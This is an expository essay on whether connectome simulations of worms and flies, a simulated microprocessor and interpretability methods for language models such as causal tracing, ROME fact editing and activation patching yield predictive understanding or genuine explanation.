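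Jain and Lichtman (2026) write in *From Pixels to Minds* that a "grand synthesis" of the worm's genes, development, wiring and behaviour has been elusive. They define understanding a circuit partly as the ability to predict what changing it will do, and OpenWorm has adopted a similar standard for its future work. OpenWorm's *DD010* (2026) would require every change to the simulation to pass tests on single cells, network activity, movement and the effects of interventions. The roadmap sets a minimum correlation of 0.5 between simulated network activity and the measurements by Randi and colleagues. It also proposes adding the withdrawal from touch by December 2026, more than 40 years after biologists explained the circuit.

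## The fly connectome: judging a map by what it predicts

An adult fruit fly, *Drosophila melanogaster*, has about 400 times as many neurons as the worm and 7,000 times as many synapses (Kyllmann and Keesey, 2026, *Connectomes*). Researchers made the first electron microscope images public in 2018. Software then traced the neurons through the images, and people corrected its mistakes. The resulting map of the central brain contains more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synaptic connections (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024, *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*). Newer maps also cover the nerve cord, which does much the same job as a spinal cord. Researchers can also predict from the images which transmitter each neuron releases, and so whether it probably excites or inhibits its partners.

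A person can sometimes work out what a circuit does by studying its wiring diagram. Dm3 cells, in the part of the fly's brain that handles vision, had seemed to send out their fibres at random. When researchers sorted the cells by their connections, they found three subtypes, each with fibres running along a different axis of the eye's hexagonal grid. Seung (2024) predicted from this, in *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, that the cells help the fly see shapes by detecting the orientation of edges. Kyllmann and Keesey report that recordings from living flies later confirmed the prediction.

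Seung's circuit has only six cell types, but for larger circuits researchers usually need a simulation. Before the full map existed, some groups simulated about 15% of the fly's neurons and guessed the connections partly from how close together the neurons lay. Zanichelli and colleagues judge that these models had limited power to predict what particular neurons do.

### Training the wiring to detect motion

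In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) asked whether they could predict the activity of individual neurons from a circuit's wiring and the job it does. They chose the circuit that detects motion and pieced together a map of 64 cell types from several partial reconstructions. The fly's visual system consists of many nearly identical columns, so they repeated the map across 721 columns to produce a network of 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections.

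The map fixed which neurons were connected and by how many synapses, and data on gene activity fixed whether each connection excited or inhibited. The researchers didn't know how quickly each type of neuron responds, its resting voltage, or the strength of a single synapse between any two types. They assumed these numbers were the same for all cells of a type. A connection of ten synapses was therefore twice as strong as one of five between the same two types, but not necessarily stronger than one of five between other types. That left 734 unknown numbers, compared with well over a million without the wiring.

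The researchers found the 734 numbers by training the network on video clips to estimate how each part of the image was moving, without using any recordings from neurons. A second, smaller network converted the simulated neurons' activity into this estimate. It received the activity at only one instant at a time, so it couldn't detect motion by itself. The researchers trained 50 versions, then compared the ten best with results from 26 earlier studies.

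Some visual neurons respond more strongly when light increases, others when it decreases. The typical prediction across the models matched this preference in all 32 cell types where it was known, and the single best model matched it in 30. The models also reproduced the behaviour of the fly's motion detectors, T4 and T5. T4 cells respond to moving bright edges and T5 cells to moving dark ones, and each has four subtypes that prefer different directions. The models correctly predicted that the cells feeding into T4 and T5 have no preferred direction, but they were wrong about how one of these input cells, Tm4, responds to brief flashes.

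Training contributed little to the score of 32 out of 32. When Lappalainen and colleagues replaced the trained numbers with random ones and kept the wiring, the models still predicted the light and dark preferences accurately. But they predicted direction poorly, so direction is the better test of the full method. Models given only which types of cell connect, and not which individual cells, also did poorly, so the wiring and the task were both necessary.

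Even together, these constraints did not determine which direction of motion the T4c subtype prefers. In real flies, it prefers upward motion. Some of the 50 trained models gave it that preference, some made it prefer downward motion, and some gave it no preference. The average error on the motion task was 5.297 for the models with the correct preference and 5.316 for those with the downward preference, a difference of less than 0.4%. In the downward models, two cell types that inhibit T4c had swapped their preferences for light and dark. An experimenter could therefore measure T4c in a real fly to reject the wrong models and predict the preferences of the other two types.

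### One rule for every neuron

Shiu and colleagues did no training. They simulated 127,400 neurons, nearly the whole central brain, and gave every neuron the same two equations:

dv/dt = (g − (v − V_rest)) / T

dg/dt = −g / τ

Here v is the neuron's voltage, V_rest is its resting value of −52 millivolts, and g is the signal arriving from other neurons. Without input, the voltage returns to rest over about T = 20 milliseconds, and the signal fades over about τ = 5 milliseconds. A neuron fires when its voltage reaches −45 millivolts, then resets to −52. When it fires, g in each neuron it connects to rises by 0.275 millivolts per synapse, or falls by that amount if the firing neuron is inhibitory. The researchers were free to choose only the 0.275, and the other values came from earlier studies. With these values, a resting neuron fires only if signals arrive through about 160 excitatory synapses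 at once.

The researchers began with feeding. A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, the tube it eats with, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the tube's first segment. When the researchers activated the simulated sugar-sensing neurons 100 times a second, MN9 fired in every run. After they shuffled the connection strengths, it fired in only one run out of 100.

They then activated and silenced the 200 most responsive neurons one at a time in the simulation. They found 47 sugar-responsive neurons that could make MN9 fire, including 14 whose silencing noticeably weakened its response to sugar. This narrowed the map's 127,400 neurons to a list short enough for experimenters to check.

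In a separate test, the researchers used light to activate 106 types of neuron in real flies and watched whether the proboscis extended. The model predicted that 11 types would extend it, and 10 did. Four of the other 95 also did. The model was therefore correct for about 95% of the types, but predicting "no effect" every time would have been correct for about 87%. A more useful measure is how many of the effective types the model found, which was 10 of 14, with only one false positive.

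The simulation's most surprising prediction about feeding was that taste neurons called Ir94e would suppress MN9, though less strongly than bitter-sensing neurons would. Researchers had linked Ir94e neurons to an attraction to low concentrations of salt. Real flies behaved as predicted. Activating Ir94e neurons made flies less likely to extend the proboscis to weak sugar solution but did not stop them responding to strong solution, whereas activating bitter-sensing neurons stopped responses to both.

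The researchers also tested predictions about drinking. They silenced six neurons that the model predicted were necessary for the response to water, and five proved necessary. The model also predicted that five water-responsive neurons were unnecessary, which was correct for four of them.

To study grooming, Shiu and colleagues simulated touch-sensitive neurons in the fly's antennae. Two groups, JO-CE and JO-F, connect directly to aBN1, a neuron that helps trigger grooming. They make similar numbers of synapses onto it (103 and 78), so a person reading the wiring diagram might expect either group to activate it. In the simulation, only JO-CE did so strongly, and recordings from flies showed the same result. This is probably because JO-F neurons also excite three neurons that inhibit aBN1. Silencing those three in the simulation let JO-F activate aBN1, but the researchers had not tested this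 in flies.

Altogether they compared 164 predictions with new and published experiments, and 91% were right. Without the test of 106 types, where most neurons had no effect, 84% were right.

The fly model predicted much better than the worm simulation, but it had an easier task. Most of its predictions were about whether a neuron responds or matters at all, whereas the worm researchers scored the size of each response. Shiu and colleagues warn that their model's exact firing rates are unlikely to be accurate.

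The model failed to predict the roles of two neurons, Phantom and Usnea. Activating Phantom extends the proboscis in real flies, perhaps because Phantom inhibits another inhibitory neuron. In the simulation, every neuron is silent until something excites it, so there is no inhibition to remove. When the researchers disrupted a gene needed to make neuropeptides, in Usnea alone, the effect resembled silencing the neuron. Usnea therefore probably works through neuropeptide signals, which the worm's wiring diagram also lacks.

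### The same rule in a second fly

In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (October 2026), Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues applied Shiu's equations and parameter values to a map of another female fly. This map includes the nerve cord and has 172,433 neurons and 11.75 million connected pairs. Listing both neurons in each pair would take about 51 megabytes, compared with 15 kilobytes for the worm.

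They chose 15 pathways whose effects biologists already knew and wrote down what would count as success before running each test. Seven of the 15 passed. One was the suppression of feeding by bitter tastes, which they had expected to fail because most of the direct connections along that path are excitatory. Water-sensing neurons alone made MN9 fire in Shiu's model but not in this one.

As a rough rule, a pathway worked if it supplied at least 2% of its target's input. The giant fibre, a large neuron that triggers a fast escape, makes only 13 chemical synapses onto the take-off motor neuron, or 0.5% of that neuron's input, and the simulated signal did not get through. In real flies, gap junctions also connect the two neurons, but the map lacks them. When the researchers added a connection equal to 104 synapses on each side to represent these junctions, the motor neuron responded.

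Two of the seven passes are less convincing than the others. Both involve neurons that steer a walking fly, and both counted as passes because activating the neurons on one side increased the signals to the legs on that side. But in the simulated body, stronger signals on one side turn the fly away from that side, while a real fly turns towards it.

The model of smell failed more clearly. In a real fly, 5 to 10% of the neurons called Kenyon cells respond to a given odour. In the simulation, 68% did, and most of them kept firing after the odour had gone. The researchers got a realistic response only by cutting one class of synapse to 15% of its original strength.

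They also connected the network to a simulated body. One fixed rule converts nearby odours and approaching objects into sensory signals, and another converts the activity of certain neurons into steps and turns. In nine arenas with obstacles, the simulated flies reached 95% of the odour sources. Flies whose brains were rewired, with each neuron keeping its number of connections, reached 18%, and a random walk reached about 7%. Flies that replayed the successful flies' leg commands with their senses switched off reached 2%.

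The simulated fly body driven by a worm's brain walked well because a trained network linked the two. Minnick and colleagues trained nothing, though they did choose which neurons steer. Their result with rewired brains shows that the link between brain and body could not navigate alone. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) builds the fly's wiring into a controller that learns to move a simulated body, so good movement there is weaker evidence about the wiring.

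### When the wiring doesn't determine the activity

The same wiring diagram can produce different behaviour, even when researchers know which connections excite and which inhibit. Suppose a neuron excites itself through a loop, and each trip round the loop multiplies its activity by a factor that depends on how excitable the neuron is. After 20 trips, the activity falls to about 12% of its starting level if the factor is 0.9, but grows to almost seven times that level if the factor is 1.1. The diagram is the same in both cases, but a brief recording of the neuron would show which factor is right.

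Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, studied how much a few such recordings can help. They used pairs of artificial networks: a teacher, which stood in for a brain, and a student, which had the same wiring but lacked the teacher's values for properties such as each neuron's excitability. They adjusted the student until it matched the activity of a few of the teacher's neurons, then checked whether it also matched the rest. Some teachers used the real wiring of either a circuit that controls movement in fly larvae or the circuit that tracks which way an adult fly is facing.

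The fuller paper, *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, reports that the wiring often did not determine the activity, even when student and teacher performed the same task. Adding recordings from a small subset of neurons brought the student's activity into agreement with the teacher's. Without the wiring, recordings from a subset were not enough to infer the activity of the other neurons.

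According to Beiran and Litwin-Kumar, the minimum number of neurons that must be recorded depends on the dimensionality of the network's activity, not on the network's size. Dimensionality is the number of independent patterns needed to describe what all the neurons are doing. If the activity of 1,000 neurons is always a mixture of five independent patterns, its dimensionality is five. Simulating a large brain may therefore require recordings from relatively few of its neurons, provided that its activity has low dimensionality. Their theory also identifies which neurons would be most informative to record.

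The evidence comes from simulated teachers, which follow the same kind of equations as their students. Recording more neurons may not help if a real brain relies on something the student cannot represent, such as neuropeptides.

Lappalainen and colleagues also found that wiring is more informative when connections are sparse. In a similar test, they trained copies of networks that recognise handwritten digits, using the originals' wiring and task but no recordings of their activity. The copies' activity had a typical correlation of 0.85 with the originals' when 10% of the possible connections existed, but only 0.38 when 80% did. Adding rough connection strengths to the map raised the correlation above 0.9 at every density. Brains are sparsely connected, which may partly explain why the motion model worked.

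Researchers can also use a connectome to choose experiments. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* analyses a simplified model of the fly brain and finds that small, largely independent groups of neurons describe its activity best, so stimulating one group has little effect on neurons outside that group. Experimenters would still have to stimulate neurons in real flies to find out whether the same is true of the real brain.

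### A change in what counts as understanding

In an interview for Nautilus in about 2020, the neuroscientist Grigori Guitchounts asked Jeff Lichtman, a leading maker of connectomes at Harvard, whether people would ever understand the brain holistically. Lichtman said "No". He compared the brain to New York City, where too much happens at once for anyone to claim to understand it, even with plenty of information about the city. He suggested that researchers aim to describe the brain instead.

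In 2022 he was still cautious, telling Knowable Magazine in *Mapping the brain to understand the mind* that researchers would soon be able to describe the brain but not "explain it or command it". But he defended the worm connectome against critics who cited it as a failure. When he and others compared worms at eight stages of development, they saw that the youngest had much more feedback in their wiring than older ones, which nobody could have seen without the maps.

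By 2026 Lichtman had adopted a different standard for understanding a circuit. Jain and Lichtman propose testing whether people can simulate its activity under varied conditions, predict the effects of silencing neurons or cutting connections, and generate artificial connectomes that look real. They still see brains as complex. They argue that evolution has filled brains with odd adjustments that make simple explanations hard to find by hand, and that researchers will need artificial intelligence to make sense of the maps.

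Lichtman had hinted at this in the Nautilus interview, when he said that the best way to make money on the stock market is probably to know how to use the data rather than to understand economics. Under the new standard, a research group could understand a circuit even if none of its members could explain it. But the standard has no passing score, so we can't use it to decide whether getting 84% or 91% of predictions right is enough.

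Simulating activity is a test of prediction, and predicting the effects of changes is a test of intervention. Generating connectomes is related to compression, because a program that produces realistic connectomes has to capture regularities in how brains are wired, and those regularities could also shorten the description of a new connectome. But the program might be as hard to read as the connectomes themselves, and one that had only memorised a few real examples could produce convincing copies. None of the fly models described here generates connectomes.

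### The case for theories people can hold in mind

*Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?*, a 2026 essay in The Transmitter, defends the older standard. In the 1950s, Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley used four variables to describe how a neuron fires. Sodium flows in quickly, potassium flows out slowly, and together they produce a spike. The theory is short enough for a scientist to run in their head, and the essay attributes the feeling of understanding to this ability.

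The essay argues that the public pays for useful results, since the US government spends over $50 billion a year on its two main science agencies and about $200 million on its arts agency. It doesn't claim that the feeling justifies the cost of research. If unexplained predictions led to treatments for seizures, most people would probably be satisfied. The essay's main argument is therefore practical. Unlike a model that has only learned to match inputs with outputs, a compressed theory can carry over to problems its inventors never considered.

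One example is David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's discovery that neurons in the visual cortex respond to edges at particular angles. It led to a general account of how brains build complex features from simple ones, which inspired the networks that computers now use to recognise images. The essay also compares Ptolemy's model of the planets, which predicted their positions well for a thousand years by adding circles to circles, with Newton's law of gravity, which also explains falling apples and the tides.

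Kepler's laws, which the comparison leaves out, weaken the argument. The three laws are short and predict orbits very well, but they don't apply to apples or tides. Newton's theory applied more widely because it described forces and masses, which also exist outside the solar system. How widely a theory applies therefore depends as much on what it describes as on its length.

### Orbits without a law of gravity

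The essay's main evidence comes from *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, in which Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a neural network that predicts orbits has learned Newton's law. They simulated planets orbiting their suns and turned the positions into 10 million sequences. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next position in each sequence.

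The essay describes the network as accurate for the solar systems in its training set. Vafa and colleagues also tested it on new solar systems, where its predictions were nearly perfect, with an R² above 0.9999.

They next trained the network a little further, to report the gravitational force on each planet. For our own solar system they supplied 1% of the correct forces as examples, and the network's answers for the rest were poor. They repeated this with 10,000 solar systems, asking only for the size of the force, and used a program that searches for formulas to find the rule behind the answers. Newton's law makes the force proportional to

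m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, and r is the distance between them. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none resembled Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which depends only on a single mass. Three of the five left out distance altogether. As a check, the researchers gave a simpler model the true masses, positions and velocities. From its answers, the program recovered Newton's law every time.

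That check gave the simpler model an advantage. A planet much lighter than its sun follows almost the same path whatever its own mass, but the force on it is proportional to that mass. The network could in principle infer the mass from how far the planet pulls its sun back and forth. But Vafa and colleagues rounded positions to about 1.4% of the distance between the Earth and the Sun, and even Jupiter moves our Sun by less than that, so the network may have had no good way to work out some of the masses. This may not explain the whole failure, because a planet's mass stays constant along its orbit and the predicted force should still have changed correctly with distance.

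Vafa and colleagues' experiments with the board game Othello suggest another reason. They trained networks to predict legal moves, then trained one further to draw the board. It often drew a wrong board that allowed exactly the same next moves as the real one. The network had kept the details needed to predict legal moves and lost others. Transtrum and Qiu's method for shrinking models also discards details, but it does so on purpose, and the user at least has a list of the predictions the smaller model was meant to preserve.

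The orbit experiment therefore shows that near-perfect prediction, even for new solar systems from the same simulator, is not good evidence that a network will handle a different question about those systems. It doesn't show how the network predicts orbits, because the strange formulas describe its answers after further training on forces, and the researchers did not trace the calculation that produced the positions. That calculation could be a patchwork of shortcuts, as they suspect, or something more like Kepler's laws. The experiment also doesn't show that neural networks can't find Newton's law of gravity. Vafa and colleagues cite work by Lemos and others, who recovered that law from a network trained on orbits after building Newton's laws of motion into its design.

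Newton's law would have done better on the length test from the start. The training data take about 32 gigabytes as plain coordinates. The network's parameters take about 0.2 gigabytes at 16 bits each, so the network probably shortens the data considerably, even after adding corrections for its errors. But Newton's law needs only one line, plus a few starting values for each planet.

Shiu's fly model is a harder case for the essay. Nobody can hold its map in mind, yet the same equations worked for feeding and grooming, and later for several pathways in a second fly. Only two equations and a handful of numbers carried over. The rest of the model is a long record of which neurons connect, and a person can look up any connection and test it in a fly.

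## Interventions that work without an explanation: a microprocessor and a language model's facts

Researchers can look up any neuron in the fly's map, silence it, and see what the fly stops doing. In *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, Lazebnik (2002) used an old transistor radio to argue that such experiments can keep succeeding without producing an explanation.

Lazebnik studied apoptosis, the process by which cells kill themselves. Biologists were publishing about 10,000 papers a year on it, but they seemed to understand it less as they learned more facts. To find out why, Lazebnik imagined them investigating a broken radio, a system that engineers already understand. The radio had about 100 components, roughly as many as a signalling pathway in a cell.

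The biologists would buy a large supply of working radios, sort the parts by shape and colour, and remove them one at a time. Someone would discover that the music stops without a long extendable metal object and name it the Most Important Component. Another laboratory would find that some radios need a graphite object instead and name it the Really Important Component. Then someone would find a switch that determines which of the two a radio needs. The two objects are presumably aerials, and the switch presumably changes the waveband, but nobody in the story learns what an aerial does.

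This method can repair a radio with a burnt-out part, because the part looks different and someone can replace it. It probably won't help if several adjustable parts are out of tune, since neither their appearance nor their connections would reveal the problem. Similarly, the worm's wiring diagram doesn't give the strengths of the connections.

Lazebnik wanted biologists to adopt a language like that of circuit diagrams. Its symbols would mean the same thing to everyone, so a reader could recognise a familiar module, such as an amplifier, in an unfamiliar device. It would also be quantitative, as a circuit diagram is when it gives the key parameters of each part. An engineer can use these to calculate what the device should do and compare that with measurements. Lazebnik's own radio stayed broken partly because its circuit diagram was lost. Biochemists used to discover enzymes from mismatches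 between calculation and measurement, and Karr and colleagues later used one to identify Nox as a substitute for the missing protein in their bacterium.

### A chip with a complete wiring diagram

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried the idea on a real device, the MOS 6502 chip from the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Others had already dissolved the chip's casing, photographed the silicon and reconstructed the connections between its 3,510 transistors, which act as switches. A simulation based on these connections was accurate enough to run old video games.

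The map therefore passes the prediction and intervention tests as well as any map could. Removing a transistor from the simulation shows what happens when it fails. But engineering students learn a much shorter description of the chip. The chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, and moves or combines numbers held in a few small stores called registers. It adds numbers with adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording asked whether the standard methods of neuroscience could recover that description from the chip's wiring and activity.

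They removed every transistor in turn and checked whether the chip could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of 1,560 stopped all three games. Communications of the ACM gives the remaining counts: 200 transistors stopped two games and 186 stopped only one. (These figures add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.)

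The 186 transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding two binary digits, that any program might use. Jonas and Kording therefore call it "grossly misleading" to conclude that they are "game transistors", some of them used only for Donkey Kong. Any program that depends on an adder needs that adder's transistors, so trying a fourth game would probably show that some of the 186 were not specific to one game.

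*Causal Abstraction* (2023) sets out a mathematical theory of when a simple account matches a complicated system. The theory helps show how little an ablation tests, because an account of an ablation needs only three variables: the input, the output, and whether the part is intact. "Donkey Kong needs this transistor" is one such account. It doesn't describe what the transistor does, so it gives no basis for predicting how removing the transistor would affect another game.

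Jonas and Kording's other methods also found patterns that meant little. The activity of five transistors varied strongly with the brightness of the last pixel drawn, but none had a direct role in setting it. Software that grouped transistors by their connections found several types, although the chip has only one physical type. Another method estimated which regions influence one another. It correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds the results of calculations, but in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers.

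### Is a chip a fair test?

Many neuroscientists objected that a chip is a poor stand-in for a brain. In Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute calls the comparison "provocative, but misleading". A chip runs whatever program someone loads, but a brain has no separate software and rewires itself as it learns. Brains also vary in their responses and have spare circuits that can take over from damaged ones. They evolved to do particular things well, while a small team designed the 6502. Michael Lewicki of Case Western Reserve University told Communications of the ACM that one group's failure doesn't show that a whole field will fail after decades of developing specialised tools and theories.

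Jonas and Kording accept most of these differences and warn against generalising from chips to brains, but they reply that many of the differences should make the chip easier to study. It has one type of component and few modules, it does the same thing every time, and experimenters can measure or change anything in it. If a method can't find an adder under those conditions, we need some reason to expect it to do better on a brain.

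I find the reply convincing for the methods they tried, but it doesn't show that removing parts is useless. Killing cells with a laser worked well on the worm's touch circuit, where researchers studied one simple behaviour and had a wiring diagram that suggested what each cell did. Starting a video game uses a large part of the chip at once. Jonas and Kording say their experiment might have been more meaningful if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation. Sejnowski's point about spare circuits adds a difficulty that their chip experiment could not reveal, because a part of a brain may matter even though removing it alone has no visible effect. (Adversarial ablation, which searches for the combination of removals most likely to prove an account wrong, is a stricter test.)

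### Finding a fact in a language model

A trained neural network is as easy to experiment on as the simulated chip, but nobody has its design. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) asked where such a network stores facts like "the Space Needle is in Seattle".

The experiments used GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers, called a state, for each token. In each layer, attention adds information from earlier tokens to the state, and then a small network called an MLP processes each token's state separately and adds its output. After the last layer, the model uses the final token's state to predict the next token.

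To locate a fact, Meng and colleagues used a form of patching called causal tracing, which takes three runs:

1. Give the model the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown" and save every state.
2. Run it again, but add random noise to the tokens for "The Space Needle", so that the model usually loses the answer.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore the state of one token at one layer to its saved value, and let the model carry on from there.

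The effect of a state is

P(Seattle, with noise and the state restored) − P(Seattle, with noise)

where P is the probability that the model gives to "Seattle". If restoring a single state brings the answer back, that state probably carries the information the noise destroyed.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject once the model has processed its whole name, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of these middle layers could store any fact.

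### Editing the fact

If an MLP stores the fact, changing the MLP's weights should change it. Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME, treats the MLP's second table of weights, W, as a memory. When a pattern of activity k (the key) arrives, the table produces the output Wk (the value). To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME first finds the key by averaging the activity that "Space Needle" produces after 50 different openings. It then searches for a value v that would make the model answer "Paris" without changing what it says the Space Needle is. Finally, it changes the table to

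W′ = W + (v − Wk) uᵀ / (uᵀk)

where uᵀk means multiplying the matching entries of u and k and adding up the products. For the key k, the two uᵀk terms cancel, leaving Wk + v − Wk, which is v. For any other key q, the output changes by (v − Wk) times uᵀq/uᵀk. ROME uses statistics from Wikipedia text to choose u so that these unwanted changes are small overall.

The change is "rank one" because it is a single column of numbers multiplied by a single row. The table in GPT-2 XL has about 10 million weights, but 8,000 numbers are enough to specify the edit. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses this structure to identify the edited layer.

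Meng and colleagues tested the method on 7,500 false facts. After editing, the new answer was more probable than the old one in essentially every case with the original wording, and in 96.4% of cases with a paraphrase. For similar subjects whose facts should have stayed the same, the true answer was more probable than the false one 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. When they changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine, but the field it gave for the physicist Robert Millikan did not change.

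The edits only partly resembled human learning. After an edit that placed the Space Needle in Paris, the model would need a second edit to name the Space Needle when asked for a landmark in Paris. It also invented details to fit a new fact, such as Curie's vaccine. Meng and colleagues intended ROME as a way to study how models store knowledge, not as a practical way to update them. Because edits worked best on average in roughly the layers that tracing had identified, the researchers took the results as evidence that they understood where and how the model stores facts.

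### Edits succeed where the fact isn't

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) checked this for each fact separately. If tracing shows where a fact is stored, editing that fact should work better in layers where its tracing effect is large.

Hase and colleagues used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, already knew. In tracing, they used noise to lower the probability of the correct answer. For each layer, they then restored a window of five layers and calculated the fraction of the lost probability that this recovered. In one example, noise cut the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001, so raising it back to 0.462 would be an effect of 0.5. Tracing placed many of the facts outside layers 4 to 9, where ROME and a related method usually make their edits. Hase and colleagues then edited each fact in nine different layers and measured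 how far the probability of the false answer rose towards 1.

In layer 6, which ROME usually edits in this model, the correlation between tracing and editing success was −0.13, so edits worked very slightly worse for facts that tracing placed in that layer. In most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The edited layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

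These figures call for caution because ROME scored above 96% on average in every layer except the last. That left little variation for tracing to explain, and much of the 94.7% may come from low scores in the last layer. But the conclusion held for other measures of success, another data set, GPT-2 XL and other editing methods. Hase and colleagues also tried tasks that should have suited tracing better, such as erasing a fact, strengthening it, or forcing the model to give the right answer despite noise. Tracing never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variation.

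Their proposed explanation is "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Each layer adds to a running total, so a large enough addition in one layer can outweigh the others. If five layers each push the answer one unit towards Seattle, a single edited layer that pushes it ten units towards Paris outweighs them, whether it comes before or after them. This explanation partly agrees with Meng and colleagues' conjecture that any middle layer could store any fact. It also means a successful edit is poor evidence that the edited layer originally stored the fact.

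Tracing measures where the model carries information about a fact, which turns out to be a different question from where to change it. Hase and colleagues don't conclude that tracing is wrong, and it also helped show that the last token of the subject's name is the right place to edit. Their experiments covered short English prompts and models of up to 6 billion parameters, so larger models or other kinds of knowledge might behave differently. In practice, people can edit models without tracing, as in *CounterMoral* (2026), which tests ways of editing a model's moral judgements and applies ROME to a default layer.

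### Changing the output through a dormant pathway

Researchers can patch a single direction in a network's activity, leaving everything at right angles to it unchanged. This is more precise than restoring or editing a whole layer. Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed in 2023 that such a patch can change the answer exactly as expected even when the network doesn't use that direction to represent the relevant property, so researchers can be wrong to conclude from a successful patch that it does.

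A network with three units shows how this can happen. It receives a number x and should output the same number. The first and third units are both equal to x, and the second is always 0. The output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit contains x but has no effect on the output. The second is dormant, although changing it would change the output. The correct output comes entirely from the third.

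Suppose a researcher runs the network on 3 and on 7, getting activities (3, 0, 3) and (7, 0, 7). The researcher then patches the first run along the direction (1, 1, 0), which combines the first two units equally. Those units sum to 3 in the first run and 7 in the second, so the patch must add 4 to the sum, which it does by adding 2 to each of them. The activity becomes (5, 2, 3), and the output is 2 × 2 + 3 = 7.

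The output is the same as if the patch had changed the number the network uses. But the third unit, which normally carries the number, still has the value 3. The patch activated a normally inactive unit using information from a unit that has no effect on the output. Steering a network along such a direction could also work without revealing how it normally computes its answer.

Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in real language models, both in factual recall and in indirect object identification, where the model has to complete a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with "Mary". They also linked these misleading patches to rank-one edits like ROME's. This could explain Hase's result, because an edit might likewise change a fact through a pathway that the model does not normally use for it. However, they also described a case where patching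 a direction succeeded, in which earlier work had already shown where the relevant information was.

In a 2024 reply, Wu, Geiger and several others argued that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition, and that the illusions found in practice came from how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their patches. The disagreement is partly about when a pathway counts as dormant. A unit that is inactive on one set of prompts might be active on another, so a patch that looks artificial on the first set may use a normal pathway on the second.

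In the three-unit network, at least, a simple check is to remove the first unit from the patched direction. That leaves only the second unit, which is 0 in both runs, so the patch no longer does anything. A researcher could also have predicted that the third unit would change to 7, and found that it didn't. Predictions about the intermediate steps are less likely to come true by accident than predictions about the output alone.

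### When the translation does the work

Predicting a network's intermediate steps from an algorithm requires a translation that specifies which part of the network's activity corresponds to each intermediate value in the algorithm. Suppose someone thinks that a network adds three numbers, a, b and c, by first adding a and b to get s, and then adding c. With inputs 1, 2 and 3, s is 3. With 4, 5 and 6, s is 9. Putting the second s into the first calculation gives 9 + 3 = 12. If the account is right, copying the activity that corresponds to s from the second run into the first should make the network answer 12 too.

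Researchers usually allow only linear translations, which pick out directions in the activity. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Sutter and colleagues proved that without this restriction, and under reasonable assumptions, for any network and any algorithm some translation matches the two. They also fitted complicated translations to language models with random weights. These models can't identify indirect objects, but swapping activity between runs 100% of the time gave the result that an algorithm for that task predicted.

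This is possible because the translation can perform the algorithm's computation itself. As long as different inputs produce different activity, the translation can recover the inputs from the activity and compute s from them. After a swap, it can search for activity that makes the rest of the network give the required answer. The experiment then succeeds for reasons that have little to do with how the network solves the task.

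Counting the translation as part of the account shows what has gone wrong:

L(algorithm) + L(translation) + L(corrections)

Someone could claim that an untrained network is adding modulo 113. A translation that lists the right answer for each pattern of activity takes as many bits as the full table of sums, about 87,000, so the account is no shorter than the data. A linear translation that reads a number from one direction in the activity of 100 units needs 100 numbers, or 1,600 bits at 16 bits each, however many inputs there are.

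An intervention test of this kind therefore needs a limit on description length, since otherwise almost any account can pass. Allowing only linear translations may exclude too much. For example, a network might represent a number as an angle, and "take the angle" is a short instruction but not a linear one. A limit measured in bits would allow it. Sutter and colleagues say there is no principled way to trade the complexity of a translation against its accuracy. MDL offers one, because it measures both in bits, although the result still depends on the description language chosen.

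A limit alone would not catch every failure, because a translation could include the rule "add modulo 113" in only a few dozen bits and use it to calculate the answers. Fitting the same kind of translation to an untrained network is a useful control. If that also works, success on the trained network is not evidence that training produced the algorithm.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, respond to the problem by comparing networks instead of judging one explanation at a time. They start from the fact that a single algorithm can have many implementations. The most detailed account, a full copy of a network's computation, matches only that computation. An account with a single step, "the network turns the input into the output", is about as short as an account can be but reveals nothing about what happens inside, and it matches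 every network with the same outputs, particularly if any translation is allowed.

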